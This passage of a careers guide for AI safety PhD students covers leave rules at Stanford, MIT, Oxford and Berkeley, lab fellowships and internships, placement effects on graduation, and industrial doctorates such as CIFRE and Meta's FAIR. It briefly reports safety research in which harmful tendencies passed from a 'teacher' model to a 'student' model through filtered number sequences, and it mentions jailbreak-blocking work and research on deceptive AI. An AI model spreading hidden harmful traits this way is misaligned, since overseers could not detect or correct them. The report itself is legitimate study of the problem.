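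He doesn't say what those effects are, but they are easy to guess. Advisers do most of their teaching in a student's early years and get most of the research in the later ones. A professor who pays a student from a grant for two years, teaches them to run experiments and then loses them to an AI lab has trained them for that lab. If this happens twice, and both students had written about AI safety in their applications, the professor may hesitate over the next applicant who does the same, and that applicant could lose a place because of the earlier students' choices.

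Chughtai qualifies his own warning by saying that the problem isn't unique to people interested in safety. He thinks it is more a trait of "highly agentic people", meaning those who readily act on their own plans, but admits that the two groups seem to overlap. This might be a fair defence of the safety community's conduct, but it does little to remove the harm. A professor choosing between applicants can see an interest in safety much more easily than agency. If the two go together, as Chughtai suspects, passing over safety applicants would be a crude but workable way to avoid people who leave.

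His case for applying treats a PhD place as an option with little downside. That is good advice for one applicant, but if hundreds follow it, professors will notice and the option will become harder to get.

The size of the effect in practice is unknown. Some departures may even help, since a former student at a lab can become a collaborator or find internships for the adviser's other students. Staying out of loyalty can be worse for everyone. Olsson's third year at NYU made her no happier with the PhD, and whoever funded it might have preferred to spend the money on someone who wanted to be there.

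Much of the damage probably comes from surprise, which a student can avoid. Berkeley's handbook says that leaving an adviser who has invested time, energy and money in a student can be awkward, and recommends telling the adviser openly. This advice is for students who switch advisers, but it applies at least as well to those who quit. The handbook also says that quite a few students change advisers between the master's and the PhD, so leaving at that point is less likely to wreck anyone's plans. A student with an offer from a lab could tell the adviser before accepting it, agree on which papers to finish, and leave code that the next student can use.

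## Can you take leave for a lab job and come back?

A student with a lab offer may be able to pause the PhD instead of giving it up, but returning is less certain at some universities than at others. Stanford and Oxford keep a place for students on approved leave. At MIT and Berkeley, a student who takes a job for a year normally has to withdraw, and the department then decides whether to readmit them.

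The main terms below come from Stanford's *Voluntary Leaves of Absence for Graduate Students*, MIT's *Leaves, accommodations, and time away*, Oxford's *Guidance on changes of circumstance for postgraduate research students* (April 2026 version) and, for UC Berkeley, the 2024–25 EECS handbook and a page of campus policies.

| | Stanford | MIT | Oxford | Berkeley EECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | Leave of absence | Temporary withdrawal | Suspension of status | Withdrawal |
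| Length | One year, or two with an extension | Usually a semester or a year | Three terms at a time, six in total | Up to five years before the student must re-apply |
| Does the degree clock stop? | No | Students must meet the rules in force when they graduate | Yes | Courses over seven years old may need fresh approval |
| Way back | A form, filed on time | Application for readmission | Return on the agreed date, if the student meets any conditions | Application for readmission |

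### Getting permission

The University of Oxford lets full-time research students suspend their status for an agreed internship or a full-time paid job. The job should normally last at least a term and be relevant to the degree. Students are expected to agree the plan with their department at least a term ahead and to provide proof of the offer and its dates. The board responsible for the degree decides, and the regulations call for statements of support from the supervisor and the student's college. A safety job should be easy to present as relevant to a thesis on AI safety, but harder for one on databases.

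MIT students can withdraw temporarily for "significant professional or educational opportunities". They agree a written plan for their return with their adviser and programme office. Students with paid research or teaching posts can also take unpaid leave from the post for something like a full-time internship. Many stay enrolled, but they lose their tuition remission and still have to make progress on the degree. This leave suits a short placement better than a year at a lab.

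At Stanford, the department decides whether to grant ordinary leave, and the registrar reviews its decision. Stanford expects students to apply 30 days before the quarter in which the leave begins. New students can't take leave in their first quarter, so a student could not now go on leave after two weeks, as Daniel Ziegler did. They would have to ask to defer their place or wait until winter.

Students on leave from Stanford can't complete any official requirement, including the qualifying exam. Anyone who wants a master's degree in case they don't finish the PhD should therefore get it before going on leave, while they can still petition for it. Students enrolled in more than one programme must take leave from all of them, and Stanford's *Leaves of Absence* says each department must approve.

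Other universities differ on whether a job justifies leave. Columbia's *Withdrawal with Intent to Return* lists changes in outside employment as an acceptable reason for a personal withdrawal. But some American departments don't normally grant leave for a job once a student has reached candidacy, which is when a lab offer is most likely.

### The degree clock

Suspension at Oxford "stops the clock" on every part of the degree, according to the University of Oxford's *Changes in student status*. A student who suspends for three terms after two years of a doctorate still has two years left to submit the thesis when they return. Oxford cancels the result of a transfer or confirmation exam completed during a suspended term unless the student gets special permission, so it is safer to finish any assessment before suspending.

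At Stanford, time on leave counts toward the limit on candidacy. Suppose a computer science student files for candidacy at the end of the second year, which gives them five years to finish, then takes a two-year leave after the third year. They return with two years of candidacy left, but at the median American pace they would need another 2.7 years. With a one-year leave, they would have three years left, which is just enough. So although Stanford allows two years of leave, a student at that stage would be wise to plan on one.

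At MIT and Berkeley, the risk is that requirements change or old work expires. MIT's *Withdrawal, readmission* says that MIT doesn't backdate degrees, so a returning student must meet the requirements in force when they graduate. At Berkeley, students who apply for readmission must justify using any course more than seven years old, unless the department already has their approved programme of study on file. A student who took two years off and otherwise finished at the median pace would graduate 7.7 years after starting, when their first-year courses would be past the limit, so it makes sense to get the programme of study approved before leaving.

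### What the student loses while away

Students on leave lose their stipend, but a lab salary will easily replace it. Students with an outside funder may need its permission as well as the university's. Lenders may also count the leave towards the grace period before student loan repayments begin.

Students can have a gap in health insurance even if their new employer provides it. According to Stanford's *5.3.1 Leaves of Absence* (2019), a student whose leave starts before the first day of autumn classes loses university cover retroactively from 1 September. A student who had cover in the autumn and goes on leave in winter or spring keeps it until the end of August. A student who takes leave from autumn and starts work in mid-October would need other insurance for the weeks in between.

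Stanford students on leave generally can't live in university housing, and MIT students who withdraw have to give theirs up. At Oxford, whether students who suspend can keep their housing depends on the accommodation office or the college, and they lose their exemption from the city's council tax.

Oxford students on leave keep their university card, email and library access. Stanford students on leave can still use online systems such as the course site, but they have to ask about borrowing from the library. MIT students who withdraw get their account and email back only when they are readmitted, so they should copy the code and data they will need for the thesis and give collaborators another email address before they leave.

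### What will be there on return

A Stanford student who returns from leave on time files a form and pays no reinstatement fee, but one who misses the return date without an extension loses their place and has to apply for reinstatement. At Oxford, the department and the college can each set conditions when they approve the suspension, and the student confirms on a return form that they have met those conditions.

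Returning is less certain at MIT. When a student asks to come back, the department's graduate committee considers their past record, the length of the absence and the resources it expects to have. If it readmits the student, it must also provide a brief funding plan. The written plan agreed before departure should help, but the committee could still turn the student down because money is short.

According to Berkeley's handbook, "Readmission is not guaranteed." Students apply at least six weeks before the semester, with a statement explaining what has changed since they were last enrolled and how they plan to do and fund their research. They also need a letter from a professor in the department who will advise them and support them financially.

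That differs less from Stanford and Oxford than it seems to, because a student with a guaranteed place may still have no project to return to. The University of Chicago (2021) tells doctoral students in molecular engineering that leave doesn't usually affect their standing in the programme but may affect their standing in a research group. It encourages them to discuss current projects, grant funding and the group's long-term plans with their adviser before taking leave.

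An adviser may have good reasons not to keep a student's project and funding available during leave. The adviser has to produce results before a grant ends, so may give an unfinished project to another student. The money may have run out by the time the first student returns. The adviser may have moved to another university, or to an AI lab. The university might then find another adviser, but perhaps not one with the same interests or judgement. If Gleave is right about the later years of a PhD, good mentoring is the main reason to return for them.

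### Why a permanent job fits badly

A leave of absence has an end date. Oxford asks for proof of the job's dates, and MIT asks for a plan to return. But a lab that makes a permanent offer will probably assume that the new employee means to stay. A student who tells the university they will be back in a year and tells the lab nothing is misleading one of them, and the lab may spend months training someone who already plans to resign. It is better to tell the lab about the planned return before signing, even though the student could lose the offer.

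University rules can also delay the start date, and a lab with an urgent project may not want to wait. MIT students can't withdraw for part of a semester, so someone who gets an offer in October may have to ask the lab to wait until January. At Oxford, the plan has to be agreed a term ahead, which could delay the start even longer.

Returning to the PhD would also mean a large pay cut. The 2026 OpenAI safety researcher opening described earlier paid at least $295,000 a year, several times a typical doctoral stipend. A student who returned from a job at that salary with 2.7 years of the PhD left would give up about $800,000 before tax, less the stipend. The job was probably meant for someone more experienced than most third-year students, but even half that salary would be hard to leave.

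Labs often pay staff partly in equity (a stake in the company), which typically vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. Many technology companies give no equity to people who leave in the first year. Suppose a lab offers a student $400,000 of equity that vests evenly over four years, with nothing before the first anniversary. The student's one-year leave starts in late September, but the job starts in mid-October. If they return to university on time, they miss the anniversary by three weeks and lose $100,000. If they stay for those three weeks, they may miss the start of term, and if they then extend the leave for another year, they will have another $100,000 to wait for. Terms vary between companies, and some have no first-year threshold, so it is worth checking them before choosing a start date.

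Staying for the money isn't necessarily a mistake. The student may have found that they learn more at the lab, in which case Nanda's advice would be not to go back. But returning is a harder decision than taking leave, because by then the student has a salary, colleagues and perhaps a lease in San Francisco. Gleave warns that people who work before a PhD will find the pay cut painful, and this applies just as much to people who work in the middle of one.

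A thesis topic can also become outdated during the leave. If a student was studying a weakness in a particular generation of models, other groups may publish the main results within a year, or the developers may fix the weakness. A theoretical topic will probably last longer. The student can start a new topic on returning, but that takes time, which at Stanford counts against the candidacy period. Some students will come back with a better topic because of what they saw at the lab, though they may not be free to write about it.

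This is unfortunate for someone who wants to be a research lead, because a leave that ends fits Gleave's argument rather well. A student who left after two years, spent a year on a lab's safety team and then returned would get the engineering experience and still have years left to practise choosing what to research. Someone who never returns gets only the engineering experience, unless the lab gives them a mentor and some freedom to pursue their own ideas.

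### A fixed-term post

A fixed-term post avoids several of these problems. With a 12-month contract, the student has an end date to show the university, and the lab knows from the start when they will leave. The student may receive little or no equity, so they give up less by returning on time. They are also more likely to work on a single project that they can finish and perhaps publish. The disadvantages are lower pay in some cases, less responsibility, and no job to fall back on if the adviser's funding disappears. A fellowship of about four months may not require leave.

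| | Permanent job | Fixed-term post |
|---|---|---|
| End date to show the university | Only if the student commits to resigning | In the contract |
| What the lab expects | The employee will stay | The student will leave |
| Equity given up by returning | Possibly a lot | Usually little |
| If the PhD place falls through | The student may keep the job | The student needs a new offer |

The last row matters most at MIT and Berkeley, where readmission is uncertain. A student there might reasonably prefer a permanent job with a manager who knows they may leave after a year.

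A new hire can describe a job as temporary even if it looks permanent. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years to join Anthropic "for a year". Nicholas Carlini works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make AI systems fail, and had finished his PhD in 2018. He doesn't say that his contract was limited to a year, so this may only have been his plan. A lab is likely to be more flexible with someone of his reputation than with a third-year student, but the student loses nothing by asking whether the job could be for a year.

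### How many students come back?

Nobody seems to have published what proportion of AI doctoral students who take leave for a lab job later finish the PhD. Researchers have mostly studied why people interrupt a doctorate, and much less often what happens to those who want to return.

The existing figures cover college students in general, not doctoral students who take leave for lab jobs. EAB, a company that sells services to universities, reports on students who stop enrolling for a term or more. At colleges where over 70 per cent of students graduate, 42 per cent of these students returned after one term away and 91 per cent had returned within three years. At colleges with graduation rates below 40 per cent, 33 per cent returned the next term, and 67 per cent had re-enrolled or graduated within three years. Even the 91 per cent figure is weak evidence that a Stanford doctoral student at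 OpenAI would return. A college student who pauses because of money or illness usually has strong reasons to go back, while the doctoral student already has the kind of job the degree might have led to.

A longer PhD gives a student more time to drop out. The National Research Council's *The Path to the Ph.D* (1996) makes this point about total time to degree, including time when the student isn't registered. To take an invented example, if the risk of dropping out were 5 per cent a year, a student with three years to go would have an 86 per cent chance of finishing, and adding a year of leave would cut that to 81 per cent. The real drop could be much larger, because a student is probably more likely to drop out during a year at a lab than during a year at university.

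Individual cases don't supply the missing evidence. Ziegler is the clearest example of a safety researcher who has said publicly that he took leave, but his leave began before he had a job lined up. He stayed at OpenAI for three years. Anyone who took leave from Stanford now and stayed at a lab that long would exceed the two-year limit and have to apply for reinstatement, whatever their original plans.

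A career history may not show whether someone took leave. According to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*, he started a computer science PhD at CHAI, Berkeley's centre for safety research, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024 on testing whether its alignment methods hold up. He could have withdrawn, taken leave or stayed enrolled, so this can't be counted as a case of leave. People who do return are also hard to identify, since a CV may list a year at a lab in the middle of a PhD as an ordinary job or a long internship.

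Even a reliable figure for how many students return would be hard to interpret. If most stayed at the lab, that could mean the leave had made it hard to return, or that they had found something better. A student will learn more by asking their department's graduate office how many people have taken leave for industry in the past five years, how many came back, and how many of those finished. They should also ask to speak to someone who took leave. A small department may have only two or three such people, but their experience will at least reflect that department's advisers and rules.

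### What to settle in writing

The student should talk to the adviser first, before accepting the job. They need to agree who will finish each current project, who will be an author on the papers, and whether the student can return to the thesis topic. The adviser may not be able to promise money two years ahead, but can say which grant would pay for the first term back and when that grant ends. It also helps to name a second professor who would take over if the adviser left, and to agree how often the student and adviser will talk during the leave. At Oxford, departments can offer occasional academic advice during a suspension but aren't required to.

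The department should confirm the exact return date, the deadline for requesting an extension, and which courses and exams will still count. At Stanford, the student should also ask when candidacy expires. At MIT and Berkeley, where a committee or a professor must approve the return, a letter from the adviser supporting readmission is worth getting before the student leaves. The letter won't bind the department, but it will be much harder to get later if the adviser has moved away. International students need advice from the university's immigration office before agreeing to anything, because leave can end their right to stay in the country or to work.

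If the post is fixed-term, the lab should put the end date in the contract. If it is permanent, the student should have an email from the manager acknowledging that they may return to the PhD, and should check the notice period and when equity vests. They should also ask for a written answer on whether they can finish papers from the PhD while employed, since a manager who agreed in conversation may have changed teams by the time the peer reviews arrive.

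## What can a student do at a lab while still enrolled?

A student can also work with a lab for a few months without leaving the PhD. They keep their adviser, and if the work disappoints them, they go back to the thesis with some savings and perhaps a paper. This makes a placement a low-risk way to find out what a team is like before leaving the PhD to join it.

A summer internship is a temporary job that fits into the university vacation. A student researcher post can last about twice as long and start during term, in which case some universities require the student to take leave. The labs' safety fellowships last four or five months, so they usually overlap with term too.

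The terms below come from Google's *Research Intern, PhD, Summer 2027* (2026), Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Fall 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*, OpenAI (2026) and several calls for applications by Anthropic. The APIs in the last column let outside software query a company's model, usually for a fee.

| | Length | Hours | Pay | Place | Employer | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
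| Google summer research internship | 12–14 weeks | Full time | $118,000–157,000 a year, pro rata | United States | Google | Depends on the project |
| Google student researcher | 12–24 weeks | At least four days a week | $118,000–157,000 a year, pro rata (US PhD students) | A Google office | Google | Depends on the project |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Four months | 40 a week | $3,850 a week in the US | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | None; stipend | Mainly open models and public APIs |
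| Anthropic STEM Fellows Program | Three months | Full time | About $3,800 a week | San Francisco | Not specified; stipend | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly five months | Not specified | Monthly stipend | Berkeley or remote | None; external fellow | API credits, no internal systems |

Google interns earn between about $2,270 and $3,020 a week, less than Anthropic fellows in the US. Over four months, a fellow's stipend adds up to about $67,000, more than many doctoral students receive in a year.

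### Internships and student researcher posts at Google

Google intends its summer internship for doctoral students in their second-to-last year. It prefers people who can work full time for 12 weeks outside term. The duties include developing and carrying out a research agenda, though one summer allows only limited progress. Applications for 2027 close on 26 February, or earlier if the projects fill up. Google says it can take more than 90 days to reply, so someone who applies on the last day may not hear until the end of May.

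Student researchers at Google DeepMind must be enrolled in a degree. The company asks them to work in a Google office at least four days a week for 12 to 24 weeks. It still invites applications for the 2025–2026 cycle on its page, but Google has a newer advert for doctoral students who want to start between August and December 2026, which is open until 27 November unless the projects fill up first. Google advertised separately for posts starting between January and July, so in 2026 students could start at almost any time of year.

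In its newer advert, Google describes the hours, length and option of remote work as flexible, depending on the project and the host. A student who teaches two days a week might therefore be able to negotiate. But it is safer to plan on four days in an office and get any exception from the host in writing.

Google lists 19 American locations for student researchers, including Pittsburgh, Ann Arbor and Cambridge, Massachusetts. If the host team has people in the local office, a student at Carnegie Mellon, Michigan or MIT could take the job without moving and see their adviser on the fifth day.

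Google doesn't convert student researcher posts into permanent jobs, and it intends them for students who won't be looking for full-time work straight afterwards. This suits someone who wants to finish the PhD, because the post won't end with a job offer that makes it hard to return from leave. The summer internship is a better option for a student who hopes the placement will lead directly to a job, since Google's advert for it contains no such rule.

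The bigger problem for a safety researcher is getting onto the right team, since neither advert names a safety team. Google considers student researcher applicants for all its research teams, including those at Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud, so someone who hopes to study deceptive models could get an offer to optimise algorithms. It makes sense to ask safety researchers at Google DeepMind, before applying, whether any of them plans to host a student. The same goes for Microsoft and Meta, which also hire doctoral students as research interns, because a safety researcher who has room for an intern one year may not the next.

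### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

A student on a fellowship knows from the start that the work will be about safety, as long as they choose the right stream. Anthropic began its programme as a pilot in early 2025, with plans for 10 to 15 fellows who would work for six months at $2,100 a week. The pilot was aimed mainly at mid-career professionals. The programme now lasts four months and pays much better. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had taken on more than 200 fellows.

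Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. They need to be fluent in Python and have a strong technical background, but they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers.

Anthropic's call for its July 2026 cohort listed five streams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. Anthropic considers every applicant for all five by default. A student who would accept only the safety stream should say so in the application, because the other streams can include work, such as speeding up model training, that most people would not call safety work.

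Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor. In the pilot, Anthropic promised fellows weekly research meetings and discussion on Slack. If the meetings last an hour, a fellow gets twice the mentoring that Gleave considers the minimum for most people. But the mentor has already come up with the idea and decided that it deserves four months, so the fellow gets little practice at either. A fellow can learn a lot by asking why the mentor pitched some projects and rejected others. Otherwise, the fellowship is mainly good training for a research contributor.

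Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over the fellowship. If a high-end chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that pays for nearly seven chips around the clock. This may be worth more than the stipend to someone whose university can't afford the experiments they want to run, as was the case for the essayist who quit a German doctorate.

Fellows work mainly with external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs, and mostly don't get privileged access to Anthropic's models. The fellowship therefore lacks much of what makes a lab job attractive to a safety researcher. However, a mentor at Anthropic can still steer a fellow towards problems that matter for the newest systems, even if the fellow has to study them on other models.

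Fellows have done influential work under these conditions. In one project, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues used a "teacher" model with a fondness for owls to generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it became fond of owls too. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, and carefully filtering the numbers didn't prevent it. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. Researchers can run an experiment like this outside a frontier lab. Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards it later put on its own models.

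### What happened to the fellows

Anthropic has published several sets of figures on what fellows go on to do, and at first sight they don't agree.

| When Anthropic gave the figures | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| After the first cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined full time |
| Call closing in January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
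| Call closing in April 2026 | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% have published work | Over 35% joined full time |

Most of the differences probably come from who and what Anthropic counted. The oldest figures come from its first cohort, which was small. If that cohort had 15 members, the top of the planned range, 13 people with papers would be enough for "over 80 per cent" and seven new employees would be enough for "over 40 per cent". One person more or less would change either figure by almost seven percentage points. The autumn figures are better evidence of what usually happens because they cover far more people.

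Anthropic also changed what it counted. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, or publish something else, such as a software tool. Papers also take time to appear, and the July 2026 cohort was still working in early autumn. If Anthropic included those fellows in the 65 per cent, the figure may rise once they have finished.

Some of the job figures count offers, while others count people who joined. Anthropic reported that over 40 per cent had received an offer, but some of them may have turned it down. The range of 25 to 50 per cent suggests that cohorts differed a good deal. An overall joining rate of just over 35 per cent fits within that range, provided most people who got an offer accepted it. That rate can't be applied to all 200 fellows, which would give about 70 people, because Anthropic reports it only for past cohorts and doesn't say how many people were in them.

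Even consistent figures wouldn't show how much the programme helps. Anthropic picks people who do well in technical tests and interviews, and says the programme suits those who would be interested in a full-time job there. Many of them would have written papers or found safety jobs without it. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 35 per cent of fellows and 20 per cent of those applicants joined Anthropic, the programme might have raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison like this.

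Some of that remaining effect would come from the hiring process rather than training. A manager who has watched someone work for four months knows much more about them than one who has read their CV. This helps a fellow who wants a job, but it doesn't mean they became a better researcher.

Joining full time may not be a success for a doctoral student. Someone who joins Anthropic in the third year of a PhD raises its figure for full-time hires but may never finish the degree. Anthropic doesn't report how many fellows were doctoral students or how many of those went back to their universities, and a student who wants both the fellowship and the PhD most needs those numbers.

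### Fitting a fellowship around a PhD

Enrolled students can join Anthropic's fellowship if they have the time. In the pilot, Anthropic was willing to take fellows with other obligations, such as coursework, as long as they spent 40 hours a week on the research. Later calls also require full-time work, though Anthropic considers applicants who can't commit to the whole four months case by case. The University of Chicago lists the programme on its graduate education site, but USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school at the University of Southern California, recommends it to recent and soon-to-be graduates, especially those who finish in December, since they can start in January.

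A student still taking courses would find it very hard to work 40 hours a week as well. Working those hours is much more realistic after the exams, when only the dissertation remains and the adviser can agree to four months of other research.

The start date also affects how much a fellowship overlaps with classes. Anthropic planned cohorts for May and July 2026 and another for January 2027. A fellowship that starts in mid-May ends in mid-September, before autumn classes begin at a university like Stanford but a few weeks into term at many others. One that starts on 20 July runs until about 20 November and takes up most of the autumn term. The January cohort takes up nearly all of the spring. The deadline for January is 18 October, but Anthropic accepts applications for later cohorts all year, so a student could apply early and ask to join a May cohort if there is one.

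Before accepting, the student should ask the university who will pay their tuition during those months and whether they can keep a teaching or research post. Many universities limit outside work for students they fund. Fellows must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic's other fellowship

OpenAI announced a similar pilot in April 2026. Its first Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and applications closed in early May. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors on subjects such as safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and serious misuse, and are expected to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or comparable work. OpenAI says they will not have access to its internal systems.

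The dates are awkward for doctoral students because the fellowship takes up the whole autumn term and runs into the next one. OpenAI told applicants the result by 25 July, which leaves seven weeks to rearrange teaching and funding and perhaps arrange leave. Oxford expects students to agree a suspension a term ahead, so a student there would have to start asking before the offer came.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes such fellowships as part of a wider trend of AI developers paying for outside research. A lab has good reason to keep outsiders away from unreleased models, particularly if they will leave after a few months, but this limits what a fellowship can teach a student about working at a lab.

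Anthropic gives more access through its STEM Fellows Program, which isn't mainly about safety. From 15 June to 15 September 2026, Anthropic brought scientists and engineers into its San Francisco office, gave them its frontier models and internal evaluation tools, and asked them to test and improve Claude's abilities in their own fields. The programme was open to people still completing a PhD, and its dates fit an American summer break far better than those of the safety fellowships. A student would see more of how a lab works, but would spend the summer making a model better at science, which someone worried about the pace of AI might not want to do.

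### MATS as an alternative

MATS, the mentoring programme through which Nanda supervises junior researchers, has mentors from several labs. It now runs three fellowships a year. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, which falls in term, though a fellowship of that length would fit inside a summer vacation. MATS pays $5,000 a month, less than a third of Anthropic's stipend, but it also covers housing, meals and travel and provides $8,000 a month for computing.

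A MATS fellowship may also be a surer way to work with a safety researcher at Google DeepMind than answering Google's general adverts. David Lindner, who works there on detecting AI systems that deceive their developers, has taken on MATS fellows in teams of two or three. He meets each team weekly and leaves them to run the experiments and settle the details. According to MATS, he offers a list of projects and tells applicants not to expect to work on their own ideas. A student could learn a lot from him about research on deception, but would have to practise choosing projects elsewhere.

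### Do placements delay the degree?

A student who does two 24-week student researcher posts during a five-year PhD spends 48 of the 260 weeks at the company, or 18 per cent of the degree. Working there four days a week and spending the fifth on the thesis reduces that to 15 per cent. But courses fill much of the first two years of an American PhD, and 48 weeks is almost a third of the remaining three years. It is also nearly enough time for two of the six-month projects that Gleave wants students to choose for themselves. Two 12-week internships would take half as long.

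The two long placements might delay the student's PhD by 11 months if nothing from them helped with the thesis, but there might be hardly any delay if the results could go into it.

The available studies of students found no delay in graduation, but they come from the life sciences and mostly concern much smaller commitments than work at an AI lab. *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* (Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues, 2021) compared doctoral students at ten American universities who took part in career training funded by the National Institutes of Health with students who didn't. Across 1,742 students, those who took part finished 1.6 months sooner on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.7 months sooner to half a month later. The data therefore fit with no difference, but not easily with an average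 delay of more than about two weeks. The two groups published almost the same number of papers.

However, the most common activity was a one-off workshop, such as an afternoon on CV writing, which was unlikely to delay anyone's thesis. Only some of the universities offered internships. Brandt and colleagues compared interns with other students at those universities and again found no delay, but they had too few universities to pool the results as they had for career training in general.

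A later study is more relevant to AI students. *Development and assessment of a sustainable PhD internship program* (Brandt, Whittington and colleagues, 2025) followed students at the University of North Carolina who had done real internships. The 107 interns took an average of 67.1 months to get their doctorates, compared with 69.3 months for 420 students who hadn't done an internship. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). In a smaller comparison, interns averaged 1.94 first-author papers and the others 1.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance too.

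These interns were not typical students, because they had passed all their qualifying exams and had their adviser's written support, and most were within a year or two of graduating. Advisers told the researchers that internships would most benefit strong students who were likely to stay focused on their research, or students who seemed more interested in jobs outside universities. If the interns were already likely to finish sooner than average, an internship could have delayed them by a month or two without the results revealing it.

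Both groups in the North Carolina comparison also included only people who had finished their degrees, so a student who did an internship, got a job offer and never came back wouldn't appear in either average. That may matter little for a biologist who spends a month learning to write regulatory documents, but for someone who spends four months with a lab that hires more than a third of its fellows, leaving for a job could be the main way a placement affects the degree.

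The North Carolina internships were also short, at 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. A 12-week internship at Google is three times as long, an Anthropic fellowship more than four times, and a 24-week student researcher post at four days a week nearly five times. By the programme's fifth year, 92 per cent of the advisers surveyed supported one-month internships, but most advisers ruled out anything over three months. One thought a semester-long internship would "completely derail" a student.

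Advisers in AI may be more relaxed about internships, because these have long been common in computer science and an intern at an AI lab may do research close to their thesis. An AI student can also check on an experiment from another city, which is harder for a biologist with cells to look after. So a month away probably sets back an AI student less than a biologist, but AI placements take more months. The 5.7-year median for American computing doctorates can't show whether internships delay graduation, because it combines students who did internships with students who didn't. Brandt and colleagues suggested a comparison with computer science. Until there is good evidence from the field, a student can ask an adviser how long their previous students who did internships took to finish, and whether any left for the company.

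In the North Carolina study, 39 per cent of graduate students who did internships went on to a first job that matched a career interest they had stated earlier, compared with 23 per cent of those who didn't. Some of that gap may come from timing, because interns could state their interests just before the internship, often late in the PhD, while other students may have stated theirs years earlier and since changed their minds. The study doesn't show that an internship helps someone get a safety job, but it suggests that doing one needn't make that harder.

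The best time for a placement depends on what the student wants from it. The advisers in North Carolina thought internships disrupted research least near the end of the PhD, when students were writing up, and Google wants its summer interns in their second-to-last year. A late placement suits a student who is looking for a job. A student who hopes to become a research lead could do one in the second or third year, soon after the exams, to learn from a lab mentor how to run experiments, and keep the later years for their own projects.

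## How does a doctorate employed or sponsored by a company work?

A student can also work with a company for the whole PhD, through an industrial doctorate. The company's say over the topic depends largely on how its money reaches the student.

The company may hire the student, who then has a salary and a company supervisor as well as an academic one. It may instead pay a university to create a studentship, which is a funded PhD place. Or it may award a fellowship to a student who already has a place and a topic, and ask for little in return. The usual arrangements are roughly these:

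| | Who pays the student | Who sets the topic | What the student may lose if the company loses interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | The company | The company and the academic supervisor, often before the student starts | The company supervisor, data and computing power, and possibly the job |
| Studentship | The university, with company money | The academic supervisor, by agreement with the company | The company's data and advice, and the stipend if the university hasn't guaranteed it |
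| Fellowship | The company, often through the university | The student and the adviser | Any later instalments |

For the student, a company studentship is much like a place funded by a professor's grant, because the money is usually tied to a particular project. In Britain, doctoral training centres, which admit a group of students each year to work in one field, often have company partners that fund such places.

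A fellowship gives the student the most freedom to choose what to work on. But a student who gets money from a lab and never works with its staff learns little about how the lab does research. Of the three, only employment reliably combines a PhD with work at a company.

### France's CIFRE scheme

France has subsidised this kind of employment since 1981 through a scheme called CIFRE, a French acronym for "industrial agreements for training through research". New agreements rose from about 800 in 2008 to nearly 1,500 in 2018, according to *Évaluation des effets du dispositif Cifre sur les entreprises et les doctorants* (Guillouzouic and Malgouyres, 2020). Engineering and computing are the most common fields.

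The company hires someone with a master's degree on a permanent or 36-month fixed-term contract. For applications made in 2026, it must pay at least €27,600 a year before tax, according to the *Lettre de cadrage du dispositif CIFRE/COFRA*, a guide from USPN, a university in the north of Paris. An Anthropic fellow in the United States receives about that much in two months, though companies can pay CIFRE students more.

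In return, the company gets €14,000 a year for three years from ANRT, the association that runs the scheme for the government. It can usually claim a research tax credit as well. In an example from Université Grenoble Alpes, a student paid €30,000 a year costs the company €42,300 with social charges. The subsidy and a tax credit of about €13,600 bring that down to roughly €14,700, so even a small company can afford a doctoral student.

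The student also joins a university laboratory. The company and the laboratory write the research programme together, whichever had the idea, and the university's doctoral school reviews the project and the candidate. ANRT then asks an outside expert to judge the science and checks that the company can supervise a student and isn't about to run out of money. Its decision takes two or three months.

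The company and the university also negotiate a contract covering costs and the ownership of results. A reform that took effect in January 2026 requires them to sign it before the thesis starts, as Université de Lille's *Réforme des CIFRE 2026* explains. Students therefore no longer risk starting work before the terms are agreed, but someone who finds a willing company in June may well not start in September.

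CIFRE suits someone starting a PhD, not someone halfway through one. The pre-reform rules described in Université Paris Nanterre's *Les conventions industrielles de formation par la recherche* exclude anyone who has been enrolled in a doctorate for more than nine months when they apply. They also exclude anyone who has already worked for the company for more than nine months, not counting internships and apprenticeships. A student who wants to try out a company first could therefore do a master's internship there.

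### Doctorates at Meta's FAIR lab

The best-known example in AI is at Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, which opened a Paris office in 2015. Meta's *Research Assistant (PhD)* (2026), an advert from April, offers three-year fixed-term contracts to people with a master's degree who plan to enrol at a partner institution. An academic and a FAIR research scientist jointly supervise each student. Meta expects the work to be open science and open source. An earlier version of the advert, Meta's *AI Research Assistant (PhD)*, named Sorbonne University and the national research institute Inria among the partners.

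In October 2025, Meta planned to cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, according to Roth's *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division*. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) describes a much larger round of cuts in May 2026 as part of a reorganisation around AI.

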